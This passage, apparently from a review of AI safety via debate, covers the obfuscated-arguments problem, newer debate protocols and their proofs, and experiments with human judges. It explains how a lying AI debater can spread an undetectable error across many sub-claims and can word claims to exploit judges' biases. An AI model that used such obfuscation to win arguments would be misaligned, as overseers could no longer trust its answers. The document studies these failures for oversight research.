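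People can't be copied in this way as an AI system can, so the human debaters used substitutes. They could return to an earlier point in the debate if an answer surprised the other side, or bring in a teammate who had read only as far as the disputed statement. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

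Other rules dealt with stalling and overconfidence. A liar could stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's error is will regain those points by winning, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding an error.

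Overconfident debaters had an advantage when the judge only picked the better answer. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look more accurate 98% of the time than an opponent who honestly says 98%. The team therefore scored debaters by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. Under a logarithmic version of this rule, over 100 such claims, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one in each of 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, and so does worse overall.

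### An error that neither debater can find

Most of these rules help an honest debater who already knows what is wrong with the opponent's argument. In one debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the honest debater didn't know. Barnes was arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. As the dishonest debater, she argued from the Bernoulli principle (faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure) that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But she could not say which step of the Bernoulli argument failed, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent showed a flaw in it.

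She could have given the judge the perpetual motion argument instead. The judge would then have had to decide which of two large arguments was stronger overall, and debate is supposed to spare the judge that task by reducing the dispute to something small.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying, a dishonest debater could construct an argument containing an error that both sides knew was there but neither could find.

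Suppose a false claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of which rests on ten smaller claims that the judge can check. Only one of the hundred smaller claims is false, and it makes the sub-claim above it false too. The debate can examine only one sub-claim and one of the smaller claims beneath it. An honest debater who has no idea where the error is has a one-in-ten chance of challenging the false sub-claim and then a one-in-ten chance of challenging the false claim beneath it, so the chance of exposing the error is 1%. In the other 99% of debates, the judge checks a smaller claim and finds that it is true, and the liar wins.

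If a sound argument always survives a challenge and this false one survives 99% of the time, survival has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A listener who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true should now give it 20.2%. If the debate were run 100 times with a fresh random challenge each time, the false argument would survive all 100 challenges 37% of the time. Surviving them all would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raise the 20% to about 41%. But the judge could have settled the matter by checking all hundred claims. With six levels instead of two, there would be a million small claims, and neither method would be practical.

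This works only if the error is spread across many claims, and Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for that in formal logic. The liar starts with a false answer and picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. The liar then claims both A and "if A, then my answer". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. But someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to challenge. The liar can split each claim again in a similar way, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which exactly one is false.

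In physics debates, the dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The sub-claim is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many such steps, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to defend almost anything.

This is limited evidence about how well the trick works. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown that people could do it. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that they would probably work. She thought she might be suspicious of a mechanics argument that ignored a simpler approach based on energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable. Nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the errors.

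### Why the judge cannot simply distrust long arguments

An obvious remedy is to rule against any argument that is too long to check. Barnes and Christiano first consider a case in which the judge can see that something is wrong. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A liar arguing that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one to challenge could factor the number.

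The honest debater can reply with a standard test showing that the number is not prime, and a proof that the test works. The liar can then say that this proof has an error somewhere too. This should not persuade a judge, because finding an error in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If the proof had an error, the liar would probably have found it.

This inference can be made exact. Let d be the probability that the opponent would find and show an error if the argument contained one. Assuming that nobody can refute a sound argument, an argument's survival has the likelihood ratio

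1 / (1 − d)

| Chance that the opponent would expose an error (d) | Likelihood ratio of survival | 20% prior after survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 20.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% |
| 99% | 100 | 96% |

An unrefuted argument is strong evidence when its errors would be easy to find, and almost none when they would be hard to find. The judge therefore needs to know d, but often can't work it out from the transcript. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were both long, and a few wrong steps could make either fail. When Barnes and Christiano drew honest arguments as trees of claims, one tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The two debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most a few percentage points, such as about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest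 debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Honest arguments get this long because experts rarely reach their conclusions by the steps they would have to explain to a layperson. A physicist may see at once that a problem is about energy, and trust that approach because it has worked many times before. A judge who lacks those concepts needs the argument spelled out in smaller steps. That version can be so long that the physicist could no longer find an error in it, even though the original judgement was sound. An AI system may have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of a calculation that people can check may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

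A rule about long arguments doesn't help the judge tell true claims from false ones. If the judge accepts every argument that survives the debate, obfuscated falsehoods will be accepted along with truths that are hard to check, and if the judge rejects every long argument, both will be rejected. Either way, the verdict is nearly the same whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

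### When the verdict comes down to trust

When neither debater can point to an error, the honest one and the liar each say that the other's argument is wrong somewhere. The judge can check a few steps in each argument but will probably find nothing wrong, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps of the dishonest one.

The judge is left with only the debaters' reports of how likely an error is, and can't tell from the arguments which report is sincere. The judge therefore has to decide whom to believe, as a listener with a single adviser already had to do. There may be good reasons to trust one of the debaters, such as a long record of accurate answers, but that record would also have been a reason to trust the debater's advice without a debate.

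The sceptical conclusion is that where refutation isn't feasible, debate does not replace trust in the adviser's honesty, because its verdict still depends on that trust. Even if the judge can easily follow an unrefuted argument, it is evidence only if the opponent tried hard enough to refute it. As Barnes told Filan, a transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the other side played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms.

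Barnes and Christiano also believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to verify through debate. To supervise the training of an AI system that makes such decisions, people would need either to restrict debates to arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or to have grounds for trusting what the system learned from its data.

They also restate the problem in terms of complexity theory. The 2018 result about PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If debaters are limited to polynomial-time calculations, Barnes and Christiano think people can trust only conclusions in MA. This class resembles NP, the questions a judge can settle with one argument, except that the judge can use random choices and has a small chance of being wrong. In this idealised picture, the opponent adds much less than it seemed to.

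### Does the problem only narrow the range of debate?

A defender of debate can accept all this and reply that some questions are too hard for any method, including debate, but that debate still works on the rest. Barnes and Christiano partly support this reply. They think debate may let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, as long as the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. A reader suggested that each debater write out a whole case beforehand and then quote from the other's. Barnes answered that this would work when the arguments were short enough to write down, and that it was close to how she imagined running debates in practice. An AI system could write and search a document that no person would have time to read.

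Debate can also handle a long argument whose conclusion fails only if many of its steps are false. If thirty of the hundred small claims in the earlier example had to be false for the conclusion to fail, a random challenge would find a false one 30% of the time, and ten independent challenges would find at least one 97% of the time. An honest debater would therefore do better to rely on several independent lines of evidence than on one long chain. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with such arguments.

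Researchers don't yet know how often obfuscated arguments would arise. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suspected that it is often hard to spread an error across so many claims without contradicting oneself, and that people might learn to recognise the cases where it is easy. A reply suggested that in tasks such as finding the best option, giving the opponent more time would often expose a bad answer. But *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate (2025)* still calls obfuscated arguments the main way that debate could fail to give the same results as a full check of the argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* lists them as a subject of active research.

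The defender's reply is right about questions that have a short or robust argument, provided the judge can recognise it as one. But whether a debate settles a question also depends on which argument the liar chooses to make. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into parts that nobody can solve. In the debate about the pipes, the honest side had a fairly simple argument and still couldn't refute the liar's, so ruling out hard questions in advance would not prevent this.

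People would also have to know which verdicts to rely on, because otherwise the unreliable debates reduce the value of the reliable ones. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time in half of all debates and 50% of the time in the rest, where the liar has used an obfuscated argument. If the judge can tell the two kinds of debate apart, a verdict in the reliable half has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the judge can't, overall reliability is 72.5%, and every verdict has a ratio of only about 2.6.

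Debate may also fail to settle many of the questions for which people most want an adviser. Barnes told Filan that debate is bad at bringing out knowledge that comes from patterns in data. If an AI system trusts a rule because it worked throughout training, its opponent could in principle ask whether the rule had worked on the first half of the data or the second, and keep dividing until the judge could check a single example. But neither system would remember how well the rule had done on each example. Experienced doctors and engineers often know things this way too, and people have reason to listen to them even when they can't explain their reasoning step by step.

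A listener can limit the damage by treating a debate as undecided whenever neither side could have been expected to find an error. That prevents some unjustified verdicts, but it gives a debater who is about to lose a reason to make the argument impossible to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose formal rules that remove this incentive by making the side that presents the argument lose in such cases. These rules also reject some true arguments because they cannot distinguish them from false ones.

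## Debate rules designed to prevent unanswerable false arguments

Since 2023, overlapping groups of computer scientists have proposed three sets of debate rules that aim to stop debaters from winning with an argument whose error nobody can find. Each comes with a proof that honesty is the better strategy, but the proofs depend on assumptions about the arguments available to the honest side.

All three treat an adviser's reasoning as a long series of steps, some of which call for a human opinion, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. The theory models human opinion as a black box, meaning that anyone can query it but nobody can see how it produces its answers. The correct answer to the whole question is whatever people would conclude if they had time to check every step. Alice again proposes and defends an answer, and Bob criticises it.

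### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the whole argument to be written out. In the simplest version of its protocol, Alice writes her reasoning in steps that a person could check, and the judge decides the debate by checking the one step that Bob disputes. This works like the cross-examination in the 2026 proof about how little a judge has to read. The paper is mainly about how much computation the debaters need. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have little work to do. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most a number of steps proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is, and the honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Under these conditions, the paper proves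 what had been a hope, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the idea with Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office. He drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. If a language model drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every line to be sure it hadn't done the same. If an equally skilled "anti-Robert Moses" pointed to the suspicious phrase, the lawyers would have to read only that phrase.

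People often disagree about small questions too, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to judgements that vary at random. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the organisers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

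This version also assumes that if none of Alice's predicted probabilities is off by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer is off by no more than K times that amount. Without this assumption, many tiny errors in her predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The number of human judgements then grows with the square of K and not with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires around 20 million samples of opinion on the disputed step. The researchers chose their constants to make the proof work, so this isn't an estimate of what a practical version would need. The honest side is only guaranteed to win 60% of the time, which gives a single verdict a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that ratio.

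The protocol's main limitation is that Alice has to write out the full argument. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but a person could follow each one only as 1,000 smaller steps. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice could reduce this to 2,000 by writing out her own 1,000 steps, letting Bob choose one, and expanding only that one. But Bob would then be choosing among steps that no person can check directly, and Alice could include claims whose truth neither debater knows. Even two stages would therefore allow obfuscated arguments again. As a result, the protocol covers only questions for which an AI system can feasibly produce the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a computer program, this would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

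*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way for Bob to catch Alice bluffing. If she falsely claims that a huge number is prime, as in the RSA-2048 example, Bob can multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors in particular ranges. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she pretends to know them. But Bob needs test questions that Alice cannot tell from real ones, and for some problems such questions are too hard to make up. A commenter pointed out that Alice could also say that she didn't know. According to the reply, nobody yet knew how to make the idea work, but a different protocol would follow.

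### Doubting an argument without finding its error

That protocol was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025. Bob no longer has to say where the error is. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states a probability for the main claim.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob states probabilities for those.
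3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

In each round, the scoring compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its sub-claims imply. Alice wins points from Bob if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses points to him if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's next set of probabilities.

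Consider a false claim that rests on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and suppose that neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to guess, and Alice won nine times out of ten. Now Bob can give the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 90%. These figures are consistent, because he is certain that one of the ten is false and has no idea which one. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge can decide it directly, nine times out of ten it turns out to be true and she gains 0.1 points. The other time it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

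0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. Under the protocol, she also earns a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's probability for the main claim, and she loses that reward by defending a claim that he gives zero probability.

Bob succeeds here because he is exactly as unsure as Alice about where the error is. If she knew where it was, she could steer the debate towards a sub-claim she was certain was true and collect 0.1 points every time. In a discussion, Irving said the protocol requires debaters with similar abilities and some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows. He thought this should hold if they were the same or similar models and Bob could see Alice's context or thoughts, but not if Alice were much stronger.

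Real arguments rarely hide their errors so evenly, so Bob's probabilities may be much harder to work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's, Bob can always give probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. For n sub-claims, that limit includes a factor of 2^(3n), which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. Alice therefore has to divide each claim into only a few parts. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way.

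### Why the argument has to be stable

The same method lets a dishonest Bob dispute a true claim. Suppose the main claim requires all ten sub-claims, and all ten are true. Bob can put the main claim at 0% and each sub-claim at 90%, which makes him wrong by 100 percentage points on the main claim but by only ten on each sub-claim. If each sub-claim rests on ten more, he can be wrong by just one point on each of those, and his error keeps shrinking at each further level. When the debate reaches something the judge can check, Bob's error is so small that Alice has almost nothing to expose.

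Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by raising the stakes from round to round, so that catching a small error at the end outweighs everything Alice lost earlier. How fast the stakes must rise depends on the argument's stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means small errors stay small. If the main claim needs all ten sub-claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the whole argument fail.

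The honest debater's guaranteed payoff shrinks as ρ grows. With d levels of sub-claims, it is 1/ρ^(d+1), where 1 is the most anyone can win in the last round. With three levels, it is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Training would have to detect this difference between honest and dishonest play despite the randomness of individual debates.

Stability protects honest answers from unfair rejection. Bob can still defeat an unstable false argument, but if the only argument for a true claim is unstable, the rules reject it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail. They add that Alice needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist, and that training should teach her to look for it. For a programmer submitting code, this would mean supplying enough tests that the code is probably sound even if a reviewer doubts any one of them.

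The history of this condition is a reason for some caution about the proofs. The first version of the paper defined stability using each sub-claim's probability given that the earlier ones are true, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 revision defines stability using each sub-claim's overall probability, as above.

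### A guarantee that holds on average

Even the corrected theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right result in a particular debate. In the example with ten sub-claims, a lying Alice still gains points nine times out of ten. She breaks even on average because her loss in the remaining case is large enough to cancel those gains. The payoff from one debate is therefore very weak evidence about the claim.

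The guarantee is that, if training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice correctly answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions that training draws on, where ε is a number the designers choose. With ε at 1%, that is more than 95%. If she were equally accurate on true and false claims, her answer would have a likelihood ratio above 19. But someone who asks her a particular question cannot tell whether it is one of the few she gets wrong, or whether it resembles the training questions.

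The theorem also requires nearly every question to have a stable argument that Alice fully understands. With ε at 1%, ρ at 4 and three levels of sub-claims, each of these conditions can fail on at most about 4 questions in 100,000. A realistic collection of questions is unlikely to come close to meeting that limit. The designers could at least notice a failure, because Alice's average payoff would fall below a known threshold.

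Another weakness is that the theorem relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses the best reply. For each way Alice might lie, Bob has a set of probabilities that defeats it, but he may need a different set each time. If Alice changes her strategy during training, Bob has to catch up before she learns that the new lie works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

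Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with language models in *When Debate Fails*. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, on questions about long passages of text. Larger models checked the final sub-claims. Guan and Hou updated Bob's model in every round of training and Alice's in every fifth. The two models exploited weaknesses in the probability estimates or settled into uninformative play, and did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that scale was not the only cause, but an experiment with one very small model can't establish that. It does show that ordinary training may not find a good equilibrium even when one has been proved to exist.

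### Challenging arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that covers the same class of problems with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the sub-claims combine, for example that a majority must be true. Bob wins at once if he can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise, he chooses a sub-claim at random, following a set formula, and the debate continues from there. The judge checks the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

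Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim about social science that people would accept if most of the published papers on it were sound and supported it. Suppose that Alice says two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is actually false, no more than half of them can. She must therefore be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers (two thirds minus a half), and these are all among the two thirds that she counted. If Bob picks one of those at random, the chance that he has caught a lie is at least

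(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose that there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. One false entry among the 50 is enough to overturn the majority. Checking one of them at random would find it only one time in 50, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching her. Under the new rules, he only has to point out that the conclusion depends on every one of the 50 papers, and Alice loses.

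The same calculation for other majorities among 99 papers shows how quickly a wider margin helps:

| Papers that Alice counts in support | Fewest that she must be wrong about if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

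The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues use to decide when an argument is too sensitive. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing the answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the blocks containing any one sub-claim can have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have under this rule. When Alice counts 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50. If a conclusion needs all of its n sub-claims to be true, the figure is n for the same reason.

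Bob's formula comes from a counterpart to this definition that assigns weights to the sub-claims instead of the blocks. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and the overall total must be as small as possible. That smallest total always equals the fractional block sensitivity. When Alice counts 66 papers, any block that would overturn her majority contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob chooses each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main claim is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about must form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity.

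This number equals ρ, the measure of stability in prover-estimator debate. Bob can now use it directly, without estimating how likely any sub-claim is to be true or knowing anything about how Alice lies. Following the formula is a dominant strategy, meaning it is his best choice whatever she does. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for Alice if she has a stable enough argument and can answer every sub-claim in it. The guarantee also applies to each question separately rather than to an average over many.

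### How many checks it takes

Li and colleagues' protocol saves the most work when an argument has several levels. Suppose each of the 99 papers rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. The bottom level would then have 99³, or 970,299, claims to check. If the fractional block sensitivity is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false main claim.

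A single debate still provides almost no evidence. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always survives it, and a lying Alice may survive 63 times out of 64, so survival has a likelihood ratio of only 1.016. But if the debate is repeated 191 times with fresh random choices, a lying Alice has less than a 5% chance of surviving every time, and the ratio exceeds 20. A listener who started out 20% confident should then be about 83% confident. Those 191 debates need 191 human judgements, compared with almost a million for the full check.

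A defeat is harder to interpret. If the judge finds that Alice was wrong about a sub-claim, that counts against her, though the main claim might still be true for other reasons. If she loses because her argument was too sensitive, the listener learns only that she lacked a more robust one.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Suppose an argument has d levels, each with a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. To reach the right answer with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times. For 95% reliability with three levels, they need at least 58 consultations if ρ is 4, and about 873,000 if the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims at every level (ρ = 99).

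The bound holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the entire argument from the start. It assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. The bound also counts Bob's own consultations as he searches for the faulty step, so it is consistent with the 2023 result that the judge needs to check only one step.

Beating the bound would require some knowledge of how human judgement works, beyond the answers people give. Classical results in computer science are much stronger because they rely on access to the judge's program, but Li and colleagues think it is implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement. They leave open whether some other relaxation would help, or whether Bob could make better use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

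### Whether these rules still need a rival

In the October protocol, Bob only calculates how sensitive the argument is and makes a weighted random choice. Li and colleagues say that he has to understand the argument's structure, but not which parts of it are false. This seems to imply, although they don't say so, that an ordinary computer program could often do his job. The evidential value would then come almost entirely from random checks and a ban on fragile arguments, rather than from a clever opponent who wants Alice to lose.

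Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) supports this reading, since it gives protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, the method works when the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or when those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. But the method needs the whole structure of the calculation to be fixed at the start, whereas in the debate Alice can divide up her claims as she goes.

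So a knowledgeable rival seems to matter most for arguments that are sensitive but whose errors an expert would spot quickly. The newer rules don't handle these arguments. Barnes made a similar complaint in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it solved the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce obfuscated arguments. A long proof that a number is not prime can fail at any step, but debaters who know the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed step is right. She would like a protocol that accepts such arguments but rejects those in which nobody would know where to look for an error.

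### Pooled evidence and long chains

None of these papers ranks subjects by how well debate suits them, but the bound suggests that several lines of evidence should keep their advantage over one long chain under any rules that treat human judgement as a black box. Debate should therefore suit the question of whether most trials of a drug found that it works, provided well over half did. It should be least suited to questions such as whether a plan with fifty essential steps will succeed. Barnes likewise read the stability condition as excluding arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct.

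An argument's length matters as well as its structure. A chain with three links has a fractional block sensitivity of 3, lower than that of a two-thirds majority. Some long chains don't need a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

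Pieces of pooled evidence may not be independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof, for the original definition of stability, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They asked whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Sixty-six papers that all analyse the same flawed survey amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Random checks might not reveal this, because each paper's own analysis could be sound. The mistake would be in the rule that a majority of papers settles the question, which the protocol takes as given.

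*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems may make this worse, because systems with the same weights, data and training may produce more correlated outputs than different people do. A post with the same title says debate may not work for hard, open-ended research tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. That is a serious objection to relying on debate in the area where the theory is most favourable.

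Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

### When the judge is wrong about the last question

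All three proofs define the truth as what people would say if they checked everything. They can still hold when judges vary at random, because asking more people averages the variation out, but they don't protect against a mistake that most people share.

If Alice wrongly counts 17 of her 66 papers, a random check should catch her about a quarter of the time. But if those 17 papers share a statistical flaw that judges don't recognise, the judge will approve every one of them. Repeating the debate 191 times then produces 191 more approvals and makes the listener more confident in a false conclusion. A lying Alice therefore has reason to look for such a flaw. The 2023 paper left open whether debate could cope with judges who give wrong answers on a limited set of questions, and under the protocol of October 2026 the winner still depends on whether Alice's last answer matches the judge's.

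Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) separates the rules of a debate from the full human review that the debate is meant to shorten. In this framework, the review has to be designed to resist systematic error, through choices such as when to consult people, how to train them and whether to show them counterarguments. If the full review would reach the wrong conclusion, a debate that reproduces it perfectly will too.

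Prover-estimator debate may be especially vulnerable to judges' bias, because Alice chooses the sub-claims. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Alice could word her sub-claims so that the judges' answers contradicted one another. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judges or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that bias was "a big issue". He was particularly worried about using methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

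## What experiments with human judges have found

Barnes and colleagues gave up measuring small gains in accuracy in their physics debates, but other researchers have since measured them on questions with known answers. The debaters in these experiments tried to win, but nobody designed the debates to mislead the judges. People usually judged better after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. How much debate helped depended heavily on what the judges lacked and what they already believed.

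### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The earliest results came from two 2022 studies, in which Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard questions about a long text. Khan and colleagues note that people, rather than AI systems, wrote the arguments in those studies.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates about stories that the judge could not read. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). Debates also averaged fewer rounds (2.7 compared with 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

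The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team began collecting debates in February and developed consultancy only in June. Debate also had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one.

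In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters and again found that debate beat consultancy. Judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people with no help scored 60%. GPT-4-Turbo drafted each argument 16 times, and a second model chose the most persuasive draft. The team recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after a trial phase and gave each of them 47 questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

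| Who argued | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Likelihood ratio of a debate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 74% | 84% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 78% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts (2024) | 78% | 88% | 7.3 |

The last column again assumes that judges are equally accurate whichever answer is right. A ratio of 7.3 would raise a 20% prior to about 65%. Confident verdicts were stronger evidence. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%, a ratio of about 16. But in the 2023 debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

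Both teams also examined why judges reached wrong verdicts. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in the 2023 debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply properly. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of error was weak arguments from the honest side, usually badly chosen quotations. Greater skill might help honest debaters avoid these mistakes, but it would also make dishonest debaters harder to beat.

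### Why a hidden text is the easier test

In these experiments the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. A judge who sees the right passage can understand it as well as they can, so one quotation may settle a disputed point. Khan and colleagues point out that if software did not verify the quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out.

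A gap in reasoning ability is harder to close. A judge may have every relevant fact and still not see why the facts support one answer. A debater can't make a difficult proof or an unfamiliar concept clear by quoting a passage, and the explanation may itself need explaining. The stories were also short enough, at around 28,000 characters, for an honest debater to search them for whatever would expose a lie. Debates of this kind therefore hardly test the problem of obfuscated arguments. They show that human judges can use the evidence one debater finds against the other.

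Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap in 2024, using AI models as judges. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported a compatible result, that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both results suggest that the 84% and 88% are a poor guide to questions where the judge struggles to follow the reasoning, though neither result is about people.

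### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the story debates started out neutral. Two later experiments instead used questions on which people had already formed beliefs.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

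| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
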